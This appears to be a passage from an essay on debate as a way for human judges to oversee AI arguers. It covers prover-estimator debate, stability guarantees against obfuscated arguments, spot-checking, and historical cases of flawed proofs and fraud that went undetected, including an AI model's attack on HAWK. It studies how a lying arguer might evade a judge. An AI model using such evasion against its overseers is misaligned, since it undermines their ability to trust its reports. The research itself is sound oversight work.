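Prover-estimator debate, which researchers first published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, is meant for arguments that are too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the critic an easier job. Bob no longer has to find the false step. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong:

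1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These imply a new probability for the claim that Alice has just split. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted, she gains points from him, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses points to him.
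5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that one.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last small claim. Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's answer, and in which direction.

Alice also starts with more points, on average, if Bob's first probability favours her answer. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in a late mistake gains more than she lost earlier.

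Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither arguer knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the main claim still gets a probability of zero. Alice chooses a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and one time out of ten she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. Bob would probably have lost an ordinary debate because he couldn't find the false subclaim, but here Alice can't profit because she can't find it either.

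Bob needs to be able to say how the subclaims depend on one another. If he could only give each half of the RSA argument a separate 50%, he would seem to allow a 25% chance that both were true, even though he knows they can't be. Barnes and Christiano met the same problem in their own debates and let an arguer give the probability of one claim given that another was true.

The paper proves a guarantee for each side. Alice can secure a minimum average score whatever Bob does if she is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. If she always lies, a suitable Bob with computing power "comparable" to hers can keep her average score close to zero, even if her argument is obfuscated.

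How comparable depends on the number of subclaims. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) when Alice makes q subclaims at a time, which is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also establishes only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by a method that needs the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so AI developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. And the guarantee against lying is an average over many questions, so the debate can still go wrong on any particular one. (An earlier version of the main theorem itself contained an error, in the definition of stability. Three of the paper's current authors found it and fixed it.)

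### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

The exact condition uses a number ρ. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose Alice says that a drug works because 66 of 99 studies support it, and everyone agrees to go by the majority. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be bad to change the result, so ρ is about 4. If her conclusion needed all 99 studies to be right, ρ would be 99.

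Li and colleagues used this condition to design a simpler debate in October 2026. Bob may object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of her supporting studies at random and challenges it. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 studies don't really support it, so he picks a bad one about a quarter of the time. If Alice relied on 50 studies out of 99, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, but the rules let him reject that argument instead.

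If each study's reliability depends on another 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, Bob's chance of tracking down a lie falls to about 1 in 64. About 190 repeated debates would then catch a lying Alice 95% of the time, whereas checking everything would take almost a million checks. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Each side does best by being honest, whatever the other side does.

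A judge may not need a critic when a small share of wrong answers can't change an argument's result. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) showed in *How to Avoid Debate* that a single untrusted arguer can then convince a judge who makes only a few spot checks. If a 10,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are false, 100 random checks of a failed argument would find a false step about 64% of the time, and 300 checks would do so about 95% of the time. The researchers suggest making results less sensitive to wrong answers by rephrasing a question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer.

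Prover-estimator debate does not help an honest arguer whose only argument is fragile. It rejects all fragile arguments because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which was the problem Barnes and Christiano had raised. If judges ignored every argument that might be obfuscated, they would avoid being fooled by obfuscated arguments, but a critic could then overturn a correct mathematical proof just by pointing out that its conclusion depends on every line, and the proof would count as misleading.

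Li and colleagues also proved that no debate that splits arguments up in this way can do substantially better, whatever its other rules. The proof assumes that the organisers can only ask people questions and can't examine how human judgment works.

A partial remedy is to check different kinds of claim in different ways. The prover-estimator paper suggests having a computer check mathematical claims in a proof-checking language such as Lean, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This still leaves out cases such as a long legal contract, where a person has to interpret the wording and a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is either short enough or sturdy enough to verify in these ways.

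### Ten false claims in a minute

False claims in everyday arguments are usually easier to find, but a critic can still run out of time to refute them. Someone can make ten in a minute, and refuting them all may take an hour. Debaters call this a *Gish gallop*, after the creationist Duane Gish. In 2013, the programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked, without having measured it, that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now quote this as Brandolini's law.

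Good direct measurements of the ratio seem to be lacking, but Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments give partial evidence. At the speed the elite debaters wrote, one of them would need about eight minutes to write as much as the AI produced almost instantly in a single reply. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation. If a fifth were false, which is close to the rate in the team's earlier study of political persuasion, each conversation would contain about seven false claims. The debater would struggle to mention them all, let alone find the evidence against them.

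Under the definition with a budget, a speech like this could be misleading if the critic has an hour to answer it but not if the critic has two minutes. But misleading people can be expensive, as Philip Morris's plans to undermine the study of passive smoking show.

AI could also make rebuttal much faster. At ten minutes per claim, one person would need nearly 40 years of full-time work to check all the claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked with AI in that earlier study. If critics can check claims that quickly, reading the rebuttals may become the slowest step for the judge. The judge could pick a few claims at random and ask both sides about those. If seven of 37 claims are false, three random picks include at least one false claim 48% of the time, and ten picks 91% of the time. Random picks also stop a critic from attacking the three weakest claims and implying that the other 34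 are just as bad. The judge would still have to work out whether the conclusion depends on the false claims.

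## How long have false proofs and fraudulent findings survived expert scrutiny?

A critic with a free hour can answer ten false claims that somebody made in a minute, but some flaws have survived for years even though experts had as much time as they wanted to examine them. We now know that those arguments were bad, so we can ask when a critic could first have exposed each one and why nobody did it sooner.

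The cases below all involve flaws that somebody eventually found. The longest-lived flaws may still be undiscovered, so we can't infer from these examples how long a flaw typically lasts.

### Kempe's map

In 1879, the English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Every such map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed that country, assumed four colours were enough for the smaller map, and then tried to put the country back. This is easy if its neighbours use only three colours, because the fourth is free.

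If it instead has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it, we follow every chain of red and green countries that starts from the red neighbour. If no chain reaches the green neighbour, we swap red and green along all of them, which turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the country in the middle. If a chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so we can swap blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side of the chain and free blue instead.

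All of that is correct, but a country with five neighbours may need two colour swaps, and Kempe showed only that each was safe by itself. In 1890, Percy Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which the first swap breaks the chain of countries that made the second one safe. Kempe accepted the objection but couldn't repair the proof.

In 1890, Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, using no tool or theory that mathematicians had lacked in 1879. A competent critic could therefore have exposed the proof as soon as it appeared, so it was misleading for the 11 years before anyone did.

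Kempe's conclusion was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Heawood's map gave no reason to think that some other map needs five colours, so a mathematician could reasonably have gone on believing that four are enough. The map changed the answer from yes to no on "Has Kempe proved this?", which is the question to put to the judge when the argument is a proof. Nobody can defend Kempe's argument by pointing to the 1976 proof, because, like the second Lamborghini owner in Dr. Lamb's class, it supports the conclusion without answering the critic's objection.

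### A correct critic whom the author didn't believe

Voevodsky (2014) described two of his own mistakes in *Univalent Foundations*, a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The first was in a paper with Mikhail Kapranov, where they claimed that a kind of algebraic system called a *strict ∞-groupoid* can describe every shape, if we ignore stretching and squashing.

Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued in October 1998 that no such system can describe even an ordinary sphere. The core of the argument is short. The system has two ways of combining certain elements, which we can write as ∗ and ∘. Both have the same neutral element e, which changes nothing, and they obey an exchange rule:

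*(a ∘ b) ∗ (c ∘ d) = (a ∗ c) ∘ (b ∗ d).*

Putting e in two of the four places gives

*a ∗ b = (e ∘ a) ∗ (b ∘ e) = (e ∗ b) ∘ (a ∗ e) = b ∘ a.*

Putting e in the other two places gives a ∗ b = a ∘ b, so the two operations are the same and the order of a and b makes no difference. On a sphere, the two orders are only equivalent, meaning one can be deformed into the other, and the deformation carries information about the sphere. A system that treats the two orders as identical loses that information.

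Simpson acknowledged that mathematicians had in principle known for some time that strict systems have this defect. But the earlier results covered narrower definitions or particular constructions, and Kapranov and Voevodsky had noted that one of these results didn't apply to their work. Simpson's version did apply, and it showed that if two of Kapranov and Voevodsky's propositions were true, their main result was false.

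It did not show which step of their proof was wrong. According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, Simpson concluded only that there had to be an error in one paper or the other. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it failed. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's paper. (Simpson dates the original paper to 1991 and Voevodsky dates it to 1989, so he believed it for at least 22 years.)

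Voevodsky later gave two reasons for what he called an "outrageous situation": Simpson hadn't located the mistake, so it could have been his own, and by 1998 both Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations. Other mathematicians doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but none came forward to challenge its authors.

Simpson's paper was enough to make cautious readers withdraw their trust, but it didn't change the mind of the judge who knew the proof best. A reply that named the faulty step might have done so, but even in 2017 nobody seems to have been certain which step it was. Henry (2017), in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category*, wrote that most people accepted Simpson's result but that the location of the mistake was still unclear. Henry suspected a lemma that seems to assume that gluing two permitted diagrams together always gives another permitted diagram. The rules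 forbid diagrams with loops, and gluing two loop-free diagrams can create one. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) also attributed the error to Kapranov and Voevodsky underestimating how complicated these diagrams can be.

In this real case, a critic could prove the opposite conclusion but could not find the flaw. That proof was fairly short, yet the original author didn't accept it for 15 years.

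### The lemma that nobody checked

Voevodsky's second mistake was in a paper from 1992–93 on which much later work relied. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars from 1993, and none noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky found the error in 1999 or 2000, while giving lectures at which the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and a corrected version appeared in 2006.

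If ten groups had each had an independent 30% chance of catching the error, the chance that all ten would miss it would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Either the groups were very unlucky or, more plausibly, they weren't really checking that lemma. Voevodsky thought the error survived because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

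Repairing a proof can take years even when a critic finds the flaw quickly. In the same talk, Voevodsky described a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in which Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake. The new proof did not appear until 1993, and it replaced one paragraph with 30 pages.

### A security proof that broke its own rule

OCB2 is an encryption method designed to stop outsiders from reading messages or altering them unnoticed. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009. In the autumn of 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed how to forge messages in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*. They noted that OCB2 was widely believed to be secure because of its proofs.

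The method scrambles each block of a message, M, with a cipher, E, after combining it with a secret mask, Δ. It combines them by XOR (written ⊕), an operation on strings of bits that cancels itself out, so that anything XORed with itself disappears. OCB2 uses the cipher in two ways:

*first way: E(Δ ⊕ M)*

*second way: Δ ⊕ E(Δ ⊕ M)*

An attacker who obtains both results for the same M and Δ can XOR them, which cancels the two copies of E(Δ ⊕ M) and leaves the secret mask. Rogaway knew about this danger, and his 2004 paper states a rule against using both ways on the same input. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) found that OCB2 failed because it doesn't always follow this rule.

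The simplest attack on OCB2 needs one encrypted message, one altered message and a few XORs, and it always works. A critic could have found it by hand in 2004, so the security proof was misleading from the start. Cryptographers studied OCB2 extensively for 14 years without finding the attack, and one later paper offered a further security argument for the scheme.

Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu finally found the flaw while rereading the proof for educational purposes and to look for improvements. When they noticed a small gap, they first tried to repair it, because they were convinced that the design was sound.

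The first report described attacks that could forge messages but said they didn't reveal what messages contained. Two weeks after it came out, another researcher had found a weakness in the secrecy too, and three days later a third announced how to recover a whole message. Once critics knew there was something to find, they made this progress in less than three weeks.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack on it. Finding the attack took the model about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

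HAWK relies on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice, but they hadn't settled whether anyone could do so for HAWK's lattice. Claude found a usable symmetry, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but they would have to be twice as long to give the strength their designers intended. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29 (The Hacker News, 2026).

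The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project. The critics did get stronger in this case. The symmetry had been in the lattice all along, and human experts had missed it despite having two years to look for weaknesses.

Even this critic nearly missed it. One of the two copies of the model looking into the key idea dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work. In a separate project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude at first wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. It improved on the best known attack on a shortened version only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new. How much weight to give a critic's report of finding nothing therefore depends heavily on how hard the critic tried.

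The judge also has to be able to check what a stronger critic finds. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack would need about 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages, which makes it impossible to run, so people have to check its reasoning instead. Claude discovered the AES attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who weren't cryptographers, took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

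### Physics without witnesses

Unlike a false proof, which puts the whole argument on the page, an experimental paper shows readers only what the researchers chose to report. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported that he had made superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors from organic materials. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes more than two years of excitement, followed by growing frustration as other groups failed to reproduce the results.

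A failed replication seldom settles anything by itself, since the technique may be hard to master. In the autumn of 2001, Bell Labs managers learned of problems with Schön's work and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. The following spring, physicists inside and outside the company noticed that figures in different papers, supposedly from different experiments, looked suspiciously alike.

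Bell Labs appointed a committee in late May 2002 to investigate Hendrik Schön's work. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). Schön had done nearly all the measurements alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. He had deleted almost all the raw data, and no working devices remained.

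The committee did have the plotting data embedded in electronic drafts of the papers. One graph showed the resistance of a plastic at several densities of electric charge. The curves for two of those densities should have come from separate measurements, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Other supposed data came from a mathematical formula. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," Schön told the committee.

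When Schön had a chance to answer, he said that some of the substitutions were honest mistakes and that others merely gave a more convincing picture of effects he had really observed. The earlier complaints had failed because sloppiness explained them well enough, but it couldn't explain the matching curves, so this time the reversal was stable.

Without data, devices or witnesses, Beasley's committee could neither confirm nor refute Schön's claims about the materials directly. As with Kempe's proof, the critics showed that the support for a conclusion failed, without showing that the conclusion was false.

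When Schön's papers became misleading depends on what we let the critic see. A critic with the same access as Schön would have had the raw data, or found out that there was none, as soon as the first fraudulent paper appeared. A critic who had only the published papers might not have been able to expose the fraud until Schön reused a curve in a second paper. Journal referees also had only the papers. Donald Levy, a journal editor, told Physics Today that referees have to assume good faith, because evaluating a paper becomes nearly impossible once they allow for fraud.

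### Images that anyone could have examined

In 2006, Sylvain Lesné and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a protein cluster in the brain called Aβ∗56 impairs memory. By 2022, about 2,300 articles had cited the paper. Some of its evidence came from Western blots, images in which a darker band indicates that a sample contains more of a protein.

The neuroscientist Matthew Schrag found signs that somebody had altered some of these images. He hadn't set out to examine the paper. *Blots on a Field?* (Piller, 2022) reports that an attorney had paid him $18,000 to investigate the published research behind an experimental Alzheimer's drug, and that his suspicions spread to dozens of other articles. Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reports that he alerted the US National Institutes of Health, the University of Minnesota and the journals early in 2022. The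 allegations became public that July.

*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, 18 years after publishing it. Karen Ashe, the senior author, accepted that somebody had manipulated images but maintained that the paper's conclusions still stood. Lesné did not agree to the retraction.

Schrag had no special access to the experiments. Investigators like him look for clip marks, halos and shadows around a band. Piller explains in *Doctored* that these can suggest copying and pasting. Readers could have looked for these signs in the paper since 2006, so if a competent critic can be someone who examines images for a living, the paper was already misleading then. The scientists who reviewed the paper for its biology probably never thought to look for them.

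Some specialists had stopped relying on the finding anyway. Donna Wilcock, an Alzheimer's researcher who examined Schrag's evidence for *Science*, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that people in the field understood quite well that the work was "not particularly reproducible". She thought the damage was greater among patients and the public. Mathematicians had similarly stopped using Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem without drawing attention to it. When experts lose confidence in a result but don't say so publicly, they protect themselves, but everyone else still hears the argument without the criticism.

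### Why it took so long

| Case | Published | Exposed | Years | What the critic needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | Pencil, paper and a 25-country map | A hard flaw |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | 1991 | 1998 | 7, then 15 more before Voevodsky agreed | A proof that spheres don't fit | A correct critic not believed |
| Voevodsky's lemma | 1993 | 1999 or 2000 | 6 or 7 | Somebody checking every step | Trust in the author |
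| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | 14 | A careful rereading of the proof | Trust in the proof |
| HAWK | Under review for two years | 2026 | At least 2 | An AI model, 60 hours and $100,000 | A hard flaw |
| Schön's experiments | From about 2000 | 2002 | About 2 | Matching figures, then draft data files | Missing data and trust in the author |
| The Alzheimer's paper | 2006 | 2022 | 16, then 2 more before the retraction | A close look at published images | Trust in the authors |

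Assigning a single obstacle to each case takes some judgment. The flaw in Kempe's proof was subtle, for example, but his readers may also have trusted him too much.

Of the frauds, Schön's had the least public evidence but was exposed soonest, probably because his results were so spectacular that many laboratories tried to copy them. Two of the longest-lived flaws, in OCB2 and the Alzheimer's paper, were visible in the published work. Only the weakness in HAWK clearly seems to have needed a stronger critic than those already available. In most of the other cases, nobody had a reason to check until one arose, often by accident, such as a lecture course or a lawyer's fee.

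The number of years an argument has been in print is therefore a poor measure of how well it has stood up to criticism. OCB2 survived 14 years of the open criticism that Mill recommended, but apparently very few people checked in that time whether the scheme obeyed its own rule. It would be more informative to know how many hours competent people had spent trying to break it, and whether they had anything to gain by succeeding.

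### Was HAWK misleading in 2025?

In 2025, HAWK's claimed strength was misleading if the definition allows any possible critic, because the symmetry already existed. If the definition allows only the critics available at the time, the claim was probably not misleading, though a human team might still have found the symmetry with more time or luck, and Claude built on published work.

The definition with a budget can express the second reading if the budget includes only the tools that exist on a given date. The result for Kempe's proof and OCB2 is the same at every date after publication, because ordinary tools were enough to expose their flaws. The result for HAWK changes in 2026 at the latest.

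The two readings suit different purposes. An engineer who chose OCB2 in 2010 relied on a misleading proof, but we'd hardly call the engineer careless for trusting an international standard. We need critics of that time to judge whether someone should have known better, and the best critic available today to decide whether to keep using OCB2.

Under this definition, an argument can change from "not misleading" to "misleading" as critics grow stronger, and back again as first arguers grow stronger. Suppose a critic raises a mistaken objection to a sound proof in 2020, and refuting the objection takes a calculation that nobody can do. The proof counts as misleading. If an AI model does the calculation in 2026, the author can answer the critic, and the proof no longer counts as misleading. Each result should therefore include a date and a description of the critic, such as "no reversal by July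 2026, after two years of expert review and 60 hours of work by an AI model".

### What a formal check leaves open

Voevodsky's mistakes frightened him, and he came to think that the only lasting remedy was to have computers check mathematical reasoning. In a *proof assistant*, a mathematician writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The first such system, Automath, dates from 1968, and Lean is a more recent one. When Voevodsky looked for a practical proof assistant around 2000, he couldn't find any. By 2014 he was using one for his own mathematics and no longer worried all the time about mistakes.

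A proof assistant would have rejected Kempe's proof at the second swap, because he couldn't have proved that the first swap left intact the chain of regions the second relied on. Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. Checking OCB2's proof in the same way would have required someone to prove that the scheme obeyed the rule about the two uses of the cipher, which it didn't. A proof assistant checks every step, however familiar the step looks and whatever the author's reputation.

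A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a bridge's strength minus its load is never negative, and writes both as natural numbers. Lean will accept the proof, but the same proof works for a bridge too weak to carry its load.

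Readers can miss the limits of a correct theorem. The attacks that recover OCB2 messages need an active attacker, who can send altered messages and see how the receiver's system responds. A theorem that OCB2 keeps messages secret from someone who only listens could therefore be true, and a computer could check every line of its proof. A company that read the theorem as "OCB2 keeps messages secret" would still be badly wrong.

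Assumptions need the same attention. A proof may show that a signature scheme is secure *if* a certain lattice problem is hard, and a program can check that proof without confirming that the problem is hard. Claude's attack on HAWK worked by finding a symmetry that made the problem easier than experts had thought. With experiments, such a check leaves even more unverified. A program could verify every calculation in one of Schön's papers without detecting that nobody had made the measurements.

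When a computer has checked a thousand-page proof, a critic doesn't need to check the steps, only the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind it. Those may fill only a few pages, and the judge can often settle a dispute about them by trying a simple case, such as the cardboard bridge.
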